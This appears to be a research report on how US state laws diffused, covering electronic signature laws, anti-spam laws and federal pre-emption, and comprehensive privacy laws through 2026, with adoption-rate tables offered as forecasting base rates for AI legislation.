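Utah's act spread less widely than early reports suggested. Utah officials handed out copies at a national meeting of state governments in 1996. Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* quoted the director of the state's information technology commission as saying that "everyone is now saying the standard is in place", and listed Oregon, Hawaii, Washington, California and Georgia among the governments using the act as a blueprint. Of those five states, only Washington went on to enact Utah's model. California's legislature had considered it and turned it down, partly for fear of distorting the market in favour of one technology.

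Gidari and Morgan, lawyers at Perkins Coie, recorded the laws that states enacted in two surveys, *Survey of Electronic and Digital Signature Legislative Initiatives in the United States* (1997) and *Survey of Electronic and Digital Signature Legislative Initiatives* (1998). They separated general laws, which covered both public and private dealings, from limited ones, which covered only a narrow field such as medical records or tax returns.

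| | September 1997 | April 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| States with limited laws | 23 (36 laws) | 29 (43 laws) |
| States with general laws | 10 (13 laws) | 13 (18 laws) |
| States that had followed Utah's model | 2 | 2 |

The two followers were Washington, in 1996, and Minnesota. Later counts are slightly higher, partly because they define the model more loosely. Wittie and Winn name five followers, and Scoville counted at least six states, including Utah, that regulated certificate authorities. By any of these counts, Utah's design never came close to being adopted by ten states, even though electronic signature laws in general were spreading quickly.

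### The uniform act and the federal act

In 1997 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now the Uniform Law Commission, began work on a model law. The commission consists of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft statutes for all of them. Early drafts of the model law gave extra legal weight to "secure" signatures, an idea from a draft Illinois bill, but the drafters had dropped this by early 1998. The commission approved the final text, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), at its annual meeting in Denver in July 1999.

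The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is technology-neutral. An electronic record satisfies a law that requires writing, and an electronic signature satisfies a law that requires a signature, as long as the parties have agreed to deal electronically. Their agreement can be implied from the circumstances.

The table shows how many states enacted UETA, according to a list kept by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). UNCITRAL's model law influenced UETA.

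| Year | Enactments | Running total | Annual adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| 2000 | 22 | 24 | 46% |
| 2001 | 14 | 38 | 54% |
| 2002 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 2003 | 3 | 43 | 30% |
| 2004 | 3 | 46 | 43% |
| 2005–08 | 0 | 46 | 0% |
| 2009 | 1 (Georgia) | 47 | 25% |
| 2010–19 | 0 | 47 | 0% |
| 2020 | 1 (Washington) | 48 | 33% |
| 2021 | 1 (Illinois) | 49 | 50% |

The list seems to date New Jersey's act a year early, since the governor signed it in June 2001, but correcting the date would barely change the results. The high adoption rates after 2004 mean little because so few states were left to adopt.

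California was the first state to adopt the uniform act, in September 1999, but its legislature changed the text heavily at the urging of consumer groups. Technology and financial companies worried that other states would do the same, and that national adoption would take too long in any case. They asked Congress for a federal law based on the uniform act. President Clinton signed the result, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), on 30 June 2000.

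E-SIGN made electronic signatures and records valid in interstate and foreign commerce, regardless of state law. But according to DLA Piper's *So you want to go digital* (2019), a state can "modify, limit or supersede" E-SIGN's main rule in two ways. It can enact the official text of UETA, or it can pass another law that is consistent with E-SIGN and favours no particular technology. The later federal act on spam, by contrast, displaced most state laws on the subject.

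States therefore had a reason to enact UETA, and to enact it without California's changes. A New Jersey report, *UETA Project* (2000), criticized the federal act as an intrusion on state sovereignty. UETA also settled matters that E-SIGN left out, such as when a message counts as received and what happens if someone makes a mistake in an online contract. The National Notary Association's *WA Senate Bill 6028* attributes UETA's near-universal adoption to E-SIGN, because states wanted their own law to govern.

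The dates only partly support that explanation. Eighteen states had already enacted UETA when Clinton signed E-SIGN, and Wittie and Winn report that eleven more were considering it. States adopted UETA nearly as fast in 2000, when most legislatures had finished work before the federal act passed, as in 2001. But the House of Representatives had passed its version of the bill in November 1999, so state legislators voting the following spring knew that a federal law was likely. The uniform text probably explains most of the early speed, and the federal act helped sustain that speed and discouraged states from rewriting the text.

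A model law does not guarantee quick adoption. At the same Denver meeting, the commission approved a uniform act on software licences, which consumer groups and libraries opposed. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. UETA cost the states almost nothing, businesses supported it, and the consumer groups that opposed parts of it mostly sought amendments.

### Two starting points, two base rates

The same enactments of UETA give very different lags depending on when the clock starts.

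| Start of the clock | 10th state | 25th state | 40th state | 49th state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's act, early 1995 | 5 years | 6 years | 7 years | 26 years |
| Approval of the uniform act, July 1999 | Under 1 year | About 2 years | About 3 years | 22 years |

UETA took less time to reach 25 states than the three and a half years breach notification laws took if the count starts in 1999, but more if it starts in 1995. Counting from 1995, UETA also took longer to reach its 10th state than the four years in DellaVigna and Kim's baseline.

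The annual adoption rate changes just as much with the starting year. From 2000 to 2004, states without UETA had 103 yearly opportunities to enact it and did so 44 times, an average of 43 per cent a year. If the count begins in 1996, the first full year after Utah's act, there are 303 opportunities and 46 enactments, or 15 per cent. The second figure includes more than three years before UETA existed.

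A count that starts with Utah can include laws other than UETA. If it includes any general electronic signature law, it reached 10 states by September 1997, at most two and a half years after Utah acted. If it includes only laws on Utah's model, it has never reached 10. A forecaster asked in early 1995 how many states would "follow Utah" could therefore have guessed far too high or far too low, depending on which laws counted.

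The right starting point for a forecast depends on whether a model text exists. If an outside body has approved one with broad support, the lag from 1999 is the relevant precedent, though the software licensing act belongs in the same reference class. If one state has passed a law of its own design and no model text exists, the lag from 1995 is more relevant because it includes the years other states spent on rival designs. Using the 1999 lag in that case assumes that somebody will write an acceptable model law, which the forecaster also has to predict.

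Sources give different dates for Utah's act. Wittie and Winn give 1994, while the National Notary Association gives 1996. The Utah Legislature's 2006 repeal bill, *S.B. 20*, traces the act to the session laws of 1995 and shows that the legislature re-enacted most of it in 1996.

### The last states, and Utah's repeal

Georgia, Washington, Illinois and New York were the only states without UETA after 2004, and each had passed its own general law before E-SIGN. Those laws cannot fully explain the delay, because Florida and Minnesota had also passed their own and still enacted UETA in 2000. E-SIGN also made UETA less urgent, since electronic contracts were already valid in these states under federal law. A new state law would have changed little, just as the last breach notification laws probably did.

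Washington's delay was the strangest, since its law followed the Utah model that most states had rejected. Supporters of a 2012 bill to replace it with UETA called the old law a "relic of a bygone era" and pointed out that 47 states had adopted the uniform act (Washington State Legislature, 2011), but the bill failed. The governor signed a repeal of the old law in April 2019 (National Notary Association, *WA House Bill 1908*) and signed UETA on 18 March 2020, effective 11 June (Plural, *SB 6028*). Illinois replaced its 1998 law with UETA on 25 June 2021, effective immediately.

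New York has never enacted UETA. Governor George Pataki signed the state's Electronic Signatures and Records Act on 28 September 1999, and it took effect the following March, according to Thelen Reid's *California Is First State In Nation To Adopt Electronic Contracting Law*. The act gives an electronic signature the same validity as a handwritten one, and DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) reports that New York courts read it as consistent with E-SIGN. The count of 49 therefore includes California, whose version has a long list of exemptions, but not New York, whose law has much the same effect as UETA.

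Utah changed course much sooner than Washington. Its governor signed UETA on 7 March 2000 (Utah Legislature, *S.B. 125 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, 2000), and for six years the state had both UETA and its Digital Signature Act. On 10 March 2006 the governor signed a repeal of the Digital Signature Act, and the repeal took effect on 1 May. National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons: the act's commitment to one technology, public-key cryptography, conflicted with UETA and E-SIGN, and few people in Utah had used that technology. Public-key cryptography had succeeded in securing connections to websites, but the public did not adopt it for signing contracts.

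Other states can therefore follow a first adopter in regulating a subject without copying its design. Utah showed that legislatures would act on electronic signatures, but it later adopted a text written for all the states, after other states had done so. Colorado also later replaced its pioneering AI act. A forecast about a first law should give separate probabilities that other states will legislate on the subject and that they will copy the first state's method. Repeal is a late sign that a design has lost favour. Gidari and Morgan already judged Utah's approach to be out of favour in 1998, eight years before the state abandoned it.

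### The United Nations model laws

UNCITRAL has written two model laws for national governments. The Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) gives electronic records and signatures basic legal recognition and was the main source for UETA. The Model Law on Electronic Signatures, which UNCITRAL (2001) adopted on 5 July 2001, adds criteria for when a signing method is technically reliable enough to count as equivalent to a handwritten signature.

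| Model law | Countries | Jurisdictions | 10th country | 25th country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Commerce (1996) | 88 | 171 | 4 years | 6–8 years |
| Electronic Signatures (2001) | 40 | 42 | About 5 years | About 10 years |

The totals come from UNCITRAL's lists for the 1996 and 2001 laws, and the lags are calculated from the years in those lists. The 171 jurisdictions include 49 American states and 13 Canadian provinces and territories. The figure for the 25th country is a range because it depends on whether a country counts when only some of its states, provinces or territories have legislated.

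These lags are rough. For some countries, UNCITRAL gives the year of a later amendment instead of the first law, which makes the spread look slower than it was. Singapore, for example, is listed under 2010, although it first legislated in 1998. The lists also include any law "based on or influenced by" a model, a much looser test than Gidari and Morgan applied to Utah's followers. The list for the 2001 model law includes a Peruvian statute from 2000, when the model was still a draft.

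The simpler 1996 model law has spread to more than twice as many countries as the 2001 law, which fits the American preference for UETA over Utah's detailed scheme. But it also had a five-year head start, and countries that had already recognised electronic signatures had less need for the second law. A 1999 directive already required European Union members to legislate on electronic signatures, which gave them another reason to pass over the 2001 law.

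## Anti-spam laws and the federal act that replaced them

Spam is unsolicited commercial email, usually sent in bulk. Sending it costs almost nothing, while recipients and internet service providers lose time and pay for filters and extra servers. Nevada enacted the first state law against spam in July 1997, and by the end of 2003 thirty-six states had one. Congress then passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaced most of the provisions in those laws. Unlike E-SIGN, the act gave states no way to substitute their own rules on honest advertising email.

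### From Nevada to thirty-six states

In 1997 legislators in five states proposed banning unsolicited commercial email altogether, according to Sorkin's *Spam Legislation in the United States* (2003). None of the bans passed, but Nevada passed a milder version of its bill, which required senders to make clear that their messages were advertisements, identify themselves and explain how to decline further messages.

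Sorkin gives a total but no annual figures, so the annual figures in the table come from comparing lists from different dates: Salon's *States outlaw spam* (2000), the American Bar Association's *Privacy Regulation* (2002), Smith's report for Congress, *Junk E-Mail* (2003), and Ford's *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). Where the lists do not separate years, the table combines them.

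| Period | States | Number | Running total | Annual adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nevada | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1998–99 | California, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Iowa, Louisiana, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Virginia, Washington, West Virginia | 13 | 14 | About 14% |
| 2000–01 | Arkansas, Colorado, Idaho, Missouri, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 6 | 20 | About 9% |
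| 2002 | Kansas, Maryland, Minnesota, Ohio, South Dakota, Utah | 6 | 26 | 20% |
| 2003 | Alaska, Arizona, Indiana, Maine, Michigan, New Mexico, North Dakota, Oregon, Texas, Wyoming | 10 | 36 | 42% |

The 10th state probably passed a spam law in 1999, about two years after Nevada, and the 25th in the first half of 2002, just under five years after Nevada. Breach notification laws took longer to reach the 10th state (2.7 years) but less time to reach the 25th (3.5 years). From 1998 to 2003, the annual adoption rate for spam laws averaged about 16 per cent. New York, first in Walker's ranking of innovative states, was among the fourteen states that still had no spam law.

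Legal doubt may explain the lull in 2000 and 2001. The US Constitution prevents states from unduly burdening interstate commerce, and in 2000 trial courts in Washington and California struck down their states' spam laws on that ground. Higher courts reversed both rulings (Alongi, *Has the U.S. Canned Spam?*, 2004). In 2001 Washington's Supreme Court held, in a case against an Oregon spammer named Jason Heckel, that the state's law burdened spammers only with a duty to be truthful. A California appeal court upheld California's law in 2002.

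Adoptions picked up after these decisions, but spam was also getting much worse. According to figures from the filtering company Brightmail, quoted by Smith, spam rose from 8 per cent of all email in January 2001 to 45 per cent in January 2003. The growth of spam better explains 2003, when the adoption rate doubled without any new ruling of similar importance.

### Why the totals differ

Sources disagree on how many states had anti-spam laws, partly because they counted on different dates. Smith counted 33 states on 18 June 2003 and 35 on 24 July. Sorkin gives 36 for the end of the year, while *Marketing*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), gives 38.

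The other two may be Florida and Kentucky, which had no general spam statute in 2003 but required lawyers to label advertisements they sent by email. Adding them to Sorkin's 36 gives 38, though the match could be a coincidence.

Ford also counts 36 states, but his list is different. It includes Florida, which passed a general statute in 2004, and leaves out Utah, which seems to have repealed its 2002 law by the time he wrote.

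### Weak and strong laws

Ford sorted the 36 laws on his list by the duties they imposed, and most imposed several. The last column gives his reading of what the federal act did to each kind of duty.

| Duty or prohibition | States | After the federal act |
|---|---|---|
| No forged routing data, misleading subject lines or false return addresses (at least one of these) | 32 | Survives |
| Label such as "ADV" in the subject line | 22 | Displaced |
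| Way for recipients to opt out of further messages | 21 | Displaced |
| Sender's name or contact details | 15 | Displaced |
| No sale of software for forging routing data | 15 | Survives |
| No breach of an internet provider's rules on spam | 9 | Survives |
| No spam without the recipient's prior consent (opt-in) | 2 | Displaced |

Alaska and Wisconsin required only a label on sexually explicit messages, while Delaware made it a crime in 1999 to send unsolicited bulk commercial email. A count of states with a spam law gives all three the same weight. Only California followed Delaware, four years later. As with Utah's Digital Signature Act, many states passed laws on the subject, but few copied the design.

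Strict laws were not always strictly enforced. Delaware had not enforced its ban by late 2003. Washington prohibited only deception, but recipients could claim $500 a message, and its attorney general had won four cases by mid-2003, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. One case cost Heckel about $96,000 in fines and legal fees.

The labelling rules also conflicted. For sexually explicit advertisements, Arkansas required "ADV:ADULT", California "ADV:ADLT" and Pennsylvania "ADV-ADULT". Each label normally had to come first in the subject line, so a message sent to all three states could not comply with all three laws.

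### Laws that spread without working

By 2003 few people thought the state laws were reducing spam. Low compliance is better evidence that the laws had failed than the growth in spam, which might have been even faster without them. In April 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported signs of falsity in 66 per cent of a sample of 1,000 messages and found that very few spammers used the required labels. Booher pointed out in a law journal that the laws were hard to enforce because the worst senders usually could not be traced or had no money to pay damages. However, an analyst quoted in ADTmag's *Spinning CANSPAM* (2006) thought that certain state laws had made spammers hesitate.

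These failures did not slow adoption. Ten states enacted their first spam law in 2003, more than a third of those still without one, and most chose duties that earlier state laws had already imposed. A lawyer for an anti-spam coalition told Pew that each new legislature took the same approach, "thinking maybe lightning will strike". Legislators learning from other states' results would probably have hesitated or tried something else. Eight states did consider "do not email" registries that year, but none enacted one. Legislators seem to have responded more to public anger over the growing problem than to evidence about whether the laws worked.

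The failure of earlier anti-spam laws had more influence on states that already had one. In 2003, Virginia became the first state to make some fraudulent bulk emailing a felony, and California replaced its opt-out rule with a ban on unsolicited commercial email.

### California's ban and Congress

National marketers had adapted to the early state laws. *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1* (Archie, 2003) describes a common set of practices that satisfied nearly all of them: accurate headers and subject lines, valid contact details, a working opt-out and, for a few states, a label.

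California made that strategy unworkable on 23 September 2003 with a law that prohibited unsolicited commercial email to or from California unless the recipient had given direct consent or already did business with the sender. Damages could reach $1,000 per message, capped at $1 million per incident. The law applied even if the sender did not know where the recipient lived, and senders usually had no way to find out. Complying could therefore have meant giving up unsolicited email across the country, whereas a company could comply with California's breach notification law by sending some extra letters.

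California's ban was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. Archie reports that marketers lobbied hard for a federal law before then. The Senate passed a bill 97–0 in October, and President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, twelve weeks after California's governor had signed the ban. The federal act took effect on 1 January, the day the ban would have.

California hastened this result but did not start the process. Both chambers of Congress had passed spam bills in 1997–98 without agreeing on one, and the House passed another in the following Congress. The Direct Marketing Association, which had long preferred self-regulation, endorsed legislation in October 2002. By July 2003, the bill that became CAN-SPAM had cleared a Senate committee, and several competing bills already contained strong pre-emption clauses. Without California's deadline, Congress might well have passed a similar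 law some months later.

The act permits unsolicited commercial email if the sender follows certain rules. The message must have accurate routing data and an honest subject line, show that it is an advertisement, and include a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender must comply with an opt-out request within ten business days. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the act, but ordinary recipients cannot.

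### How the pre-emption clause works

The clause overrides a state law only if the law "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", so general laws on trespass, contract, fraud or computer crime stand. It overrides laws that do expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception" in a message or in the information attached to it. The words "to the extent" allow courts to strike down part of a statute and keep the rest. California, for example, lost its opt-in rule but kept its prohibitions on deceptive headers and subject lines.

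How much of the state laws survives depends on what counts as falsity. Ford argued that the exception should cover any falsehood, since no legitimate business needs one, and thought that states could still let recipients sue. Federal appeals courts have read the exception more narrowly. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), one court held that Oklahoma's law could not apply to minor inaccuracies in a travel company's emails, because the exception covers deceit, not mere error. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), another rejected a Washington-law claim that a marketer's sender names did not identify it clearly enough. A California appeal court read the exception more broadly in *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011), allowing a claim over deceptive emails without proof of every element of traditional fraud.

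States continued to legislate where the federal act still allowed it. FindLaw's *In Virginia, Ohio and Maryland, Kingpin Spammers Go to the Slammer* describes an Ohio bill against falsified routing data, which its drafters meant to coexist with the act.

The federal act does not seem to have reduced spam much either. *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found no observable effect on the volume of spam, and compliance with one of the three requirements it examined fell. In 2005 the FTC judged the act effective, but it was assessing a law that it enforced itself. Later research using monthly records of prosecutions and fines, summarised by LSE (2015), suggested that enforcement may have some deterrent effect.

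### One interval of six and a half years

Six years and five months passed between Nevada's law and the signing of CAN-SPAM. This single interval is weak evidence for a base rate of federal pre-emption. If Congress has the same chance of acting every year, one wait of 6.4 years is statistically compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an average wait of anything from 1.7 to about 250 years.

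Choosing this case because Congress acted also biases the estimate. Breach notification belongs in the same reference class, but Congress has not enacted a general notification law in the 24 years since California enacted one. The interval for spam also shrinks to about a year and a half if measured from the 25th state's law.

Congress acted when industry wanted a single national rule, one large state had set a deadline that threatened a common business practice, and a bill was already well advanced. A forecaster asking when Congress might displace state AI laws should look for these conditions first, because they are more informative than the number of years Congress took.

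### Spam laws abroad

Most of the foreign laws were stricter than the American federal one. The table measures their lags from Nevada's law.

| Jurisdiction | Enacted | In force | Adoption lag | Basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | July 2002 | October 2003 (deadline for national laws) | 5 years | Opt-in |
| Australia | December 2003 | April 2004 | 6.4 years | Opt-in |
| United States (federal) | December 2003 | January 2004 | 6.4 years | Opt-out |
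| Canada | December 2010 | July 2014 | 13.4 years | Opt-in |

These lags measure when governments acted, not how long they took to copy Nevada. The EU's 2002 directive grew out of European privacy law, including a 1997 directive that required consent for marketing by fax and automated calls. Austria, Denmark, Finland and Italy had already extended that rule to email. The 2002 directive made consent the general rule for all fifteen member states, with an exception for companies advertising similar products to existing customers. Japan chose an opt-out rule in 2002, largely in response to junk messages on mobile phones.

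Canada was slow partly because its government at first relied on privacy law, competition between internet providers and private lawsuits. Alongi cites the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, who was already arguing that this policy had failed and left consumers paying for spam. Parliament did not replace it until 2010, and the new law took effect three and a half years later.

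## Comprehensive privacy laws in the US states, 2018–2026

A comprehensive privacy law gives consumers in most industries general rights over the personal data that companies hold about them. Older American privacy laws each cover one kind of data, such as medical records, or one group, such as children under 13. California enacted the first comprehensive state law in June 2018, and 22 states had followed by late November 2026. Congress has tried several times to replace these laws with a federal one but has not succeeded, although it did replace most state rules on spam.

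### What the states took from Europe

Much of the content of the state laws comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect a month before California passed its law. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, explains that all the state laws define personal data as broadly as the GDPR does, covering any information that could identify someone. Most also copy its extra protection for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation, and require companies to assess the risks before using such data.

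Johnson (2026), in *The State of Privacy*, compared 21 state laws, all those enacted before Louisiana's and Vermont's.

| Provision | State laws with it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Rights to see, delete and transfer one's data | 21 |
| Right to correct errors | 19 |
| Limits on profiling used for significant decisions, such as loans or jobs | 19 |
| Consent before a company uses sensitive data | 18 |
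| A single signal that opts a person out everywhere | 12 |

The state laws omit the GDPR's central rule that a company needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, before it uses anyone's data. Companies can usually collect and use ordinary data if they publish a notice and let people opt out of certain uses, mainly targeted advertising, sale and profiling. Maryland is the main exception because it strictly limits what companies may collect.

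Enforcement is also weaker than in Europe, where people can sue for compensation and every member state has a data protection authority. In nearly all the US states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, often after giving the company 30 to 60 days to correct the problem. California is the only state with a dedicated agency and the only one that lets individuals sue under its privacy law, though only over data security failures.

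### Twenty-three states or twenty-four

Sources disagree about the total mainly because of Florida. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, counts 24 states with Florida, while Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, counts 23 without it. Florida's 2023 law applies only to companies that have more than $1 billion in annual revenue and either earn at least half of it from online advertising, sell voice-controlled speakers or run a large app store. Johnson excludes it because it covers so few businesses. The counts below likewise exclude laws aimed only at the largest technology companies.

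Two sources can report the same number of states with comprehensive privacy laws but count different states. In April 2026, Free State Foundation's *Later Rather Than Sooner* (2026) called Oklahoma the 21st state, while Frankfurt Kurnit's *Alabama Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026) called Alabama the 21st, though Alabama had acted four weeks after Oklahoma. Only the first count included Florida. Adding Nevada's narrow 2019 law, which lets people stop the sale of some data collected online, would bring the current total to 25.

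| Year | States | Number enacted | Running total | Annual adoption rate | Laws taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 2019–20 | None | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2021 | Virginia, Colorado | 2 | 3 | 4% | 0 |
| 2022 | Utah, Connecticut | 2 | 5 | 4% | 0 |
| 2023 | Delaware, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas | 7 | 12 | 16% | 4 |
| 2024 | Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Rhode Island | 7 | 19 | 18% | 3 |
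| 2025 | None | 0 | 19 | 0% | 8 |
| 2026 | Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana, Vermont | 4 | 23 | 13% | 3 |

The last column again shows why enactment dates matter. More of these laws took effect in 2025 than in any other year, but no state enacted one that year. Of the four laws enacted in 2026, Oklahoma's and Louisiana's take effect on 1 January 2027, Alabama's on 1 May 2027 and Vermont's on 1 January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026).

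No state appears to have enacted a comprehensive privacy law since Vermont's governor signed one on 16 June 2026. Jones still counted 23 on 13 November, and *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Wiley dated a week later, lists no newer law.

Massachusetts has come closest. Its Senate passed a bill in September 2025 and its House passed another on 5 June 2026, according to Action Network's *Get These Bills Over the Finish Line* (2026). The House vote was 146–0 (WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026). But the two chambers had to agree on a single text, and Suresh was still urging legislators in mid-October to let individuals sue (*To maximize consumer protection*, 2026).

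### Half as many states as breach notification

Texas became the 10th state to enact a comprehensive privacy law on 18 June 2023, almost five years after California. MediaPost's *Indiana Governor Signs Opt-Out Privacy Bill* reports that Indiana was the seventh. Tennessee, Montana and Texas followed within seven weeks. Counting Florida, whose governor signed its law on 6 June, would move the date of the 10th law only twelve days earlier.

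California was also the first state to adopt a breach notification law, so the spread of the two kinds of law can be compared by years since California adopted each. The last column shows the spread that DellaVigna and Kim's recent baseline of 5 per cent a year would produce.

| End of year | Breach notification (2002 = year 0) | Comprehensive privacy (2018 = year 0) | 5% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
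| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 34 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 44 | 19 | 14 |
| 8 | 46 | 23 | 17 |

Neither breach notification laws nor comprehensive privacy laws spread in their first two years. The ChoicePoint scandal and others in 2005 then greatly sped up the adoption of breach notification laws, but no comparable event did the same for privacy laws. Privacy laws also cost companies more, because a right to opt out of targeted advertising reduces their revenue in each new state that grants it.

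State privacy laws fell behind the baseline at first, caught up in 2023 and have been ahead since. More than eight years after California passed its law, the total has not yet reached 25 states. If the remaining 27 states act at the average rate of 2025 and 2026, the two more needed will take a little over a year. The 25th state would then pass its law in 2027 or 2028, nine or ten years after California, compared with about thirteen years in the baseline.

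As with electronic signatures, the lag is much shorter when measured from the law whose text other states used, in this case Virginia's. Virginia's governor signed it on 2 March 2021, and the 10th law of that general type, Oregon's, followed in July 2023, less than two and a half years later.

### California's law and Virginia's text

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on California's November 2018 ballot. He agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a privacy bill by late June. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting act as an attempt to head off the measure, which legislators would have found much harder to amend than an ordinary statute. Many other states do not let citizens put a statute on the ballot, so their legislatures were not under this pressure.

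Virginia's law grew out of a bill that had failed in Washington state. Washington legislators introduced that bill, which they based on the GDPR, in January 2019. According to *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), a Microsoft policy director then marked up the final draft, crossing out sections he disliked. The bill died that April, and later versions also failed. In 2021 EFF identified the Washington bill as the basis of Virginia's. *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022) reports that the Virginia bill's chief sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden, said an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft.

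Virginia's law excludes data about employees and business contacts, which California's covers, and leaves all enforcement to the attorney general. But it is stricter on sensitive data, requiring consent before a company uses it, while California only lets people limit its use. Consumer groups still strongly opposed the bill. Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021) called it "an illusion of privacy".

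Industry groups then promoted the Virginia law in other states. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Hawaii's legislators to reject a bill that differed too much from it. In Utah, a lawyer for technology companies sent a senator suggested wording, which the senator introduced as a bill. Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for large technology companies and their associations in the 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and early 2022. EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) classed 17 of the 19 state laws passed by then as drafted by industry.

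These figures measure the industry's lobbying effort but not its effect, which Feathers and Ng acknowledge nobody can measure. Both EPIC and Issue One, which published *Laboratories of Capture*, campaign for stricter laws. EPIC's count of 17 also includes Connecticut's law, which EPIC credits with some concessions to privacy. Legislators had their own reasons to use an existing text. Most have few staff, and Marsden said of the Virginia bill that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". The text served as a model law, although no public body had approved it.

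Vermont provides more direct evidence that a strict law was harder to pass. In June 2024, Governor Phil Scott vetoed a bill that would have let individuals sue certain companies. The law he signed two years later leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives companies 60 days to correct violations, according to National Law Review's *Vermont Makes 23* (2026). The legislature had been willing to go further than Virginia's, but it got a law only after dropping individuals' right to sue.

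The lighter text also appealed to both parties. Republicans controlled the governorship and legislature in 11 of the 23 states when those states enacted their laws, Democrats controlled both in 10, and Kentucky and Vermont had divided government. (Nebraska, whose legislature is officially nonpartisan, counts as Republican.) Kentucky's legislators approved their law unanimously. MediaPost's *Kentucky Governor Signs Privacy Law* points out that its right to opt out of targeted advertising does not apply to data that companies store under a code instead of a name, which includes much of the data they use to target advertisements. Party control would have been a poor predictor of which states adopted these laws, although DellaVigna and Kim found that it had become the best predictor of policy adoption by the 2010s.

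Once most states had similar laws, complying with one more cost national companies little. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit judged that Alabama's law added little for a business that already complied with the others. Companies therefore have one less reason to oppose laws in states that adopt them late.

States have since tightened several of the lighter laws. Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, New Hampshire and Virginia passed amendments in 2026. From January 2027, Delaware's law will apply to companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000, and will require them to vet the third parties to which they pass data. As with breach notification, counting only first enactments misses much of the change. Amendments can also spread to new states. According to LexBlog, Vermont's legislators based their law on the 2025 version of Connecticut's.

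### The missing year

Bloomberg Law's *Indiana, Kentucky, and Rhode Island Enforce New Privacy Laws* (2025) called 2025 the first year without a new privacy law, though 2019 and 2020 had none either. No state enacted one between Rhode Island in June 2024 and Oklahoma on 20 March 2026, a gap of 21 months. Most legislatures had already adjourned by June 2024, so the gap included only one full legislative season. All fifty legislatures hold regular sessions in odd-numbered years, so the lack of new laws in 2025 was not due to the calendar.

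Francis and Stauss (2025) suggested in *Retrospective* that the states most likely to pass a privacy law might already have done so. The revival in 2026 shows that some willing states were left, but the remaining states do seem more reluctant. In 2023 and 2024, states without a law enacted one at an average rate of 17 per cent a year. Over 2025 and 2026 together, the rate was 6.5 per cent.

Francis and Stauss also considered whether the pause was bad luck. Bills in Alabama, Oklahoma and Georgia failed in the final stages in 2025, and Oklahoma and Alabama then became the first two states to enact laws in 2026. If either had done so a few months earlier, 2025 would not have been described as a pause.

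Luck alone does not explain the lack of enactments in 2025, however. If each of the 31 remaining states had still had a 17 per cent chance of acting that year, independently of the others, the probability of no enactments would have been about 1 in 300. With a 6.5 per cent chance, it would have been about 1 in 8. The lower rate comes from the same two years, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that greater reluctance and bad luck together could produce a year with no enactments.

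Work on AI and children's online safety may have delayed individual privacy bills by taking up legislators' time, but it cannot explain why the whole country stopped passing them for a year and then resumed. Both subjects were growing, and they still occupied legislators in 2026, when states began passing privacy laws again. LexBlog (2026) reports that in one week that spring Colorado replaced its AI act and Georgia enacted a law on chatbots. Louisiana passed a comprehensive privacy law while also adopting rules on children's use of apps. Georgia fits this explanation better, because its privacy bill had nearly passed in 2025 but had still not become law by November 2026.

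The contents of the bills mattered in at least one state. Vermont and Maine considered stricter bills in 2025 and passed neither. Vermont then passed a law in 2026 that does not allow private lawsuits, while Maine still has no law. Bill contents do not explain the earlier failures in Oklahoma and Alabama, where the eventual laws closely followed the common pattern.

A forecaster who concluded at the end of 2025 that comprehensive privacy laws had stopped spreading at 19 states would have been wrong within three months. The bills that nearly passed in 2025 were better evidence than the lack of new laws that year, because a bill that almost passes in one session often returns in the next.

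### Federal bills

Congress has considered three major privacy bills since 2022. All three would have displaced many state laws, but they differed over whether individuals could sue.

| Bill | State laws | Private lawsuits | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Pre-empted, with exceptions | Allowed for some violations, after two years | Approved by a House committee |
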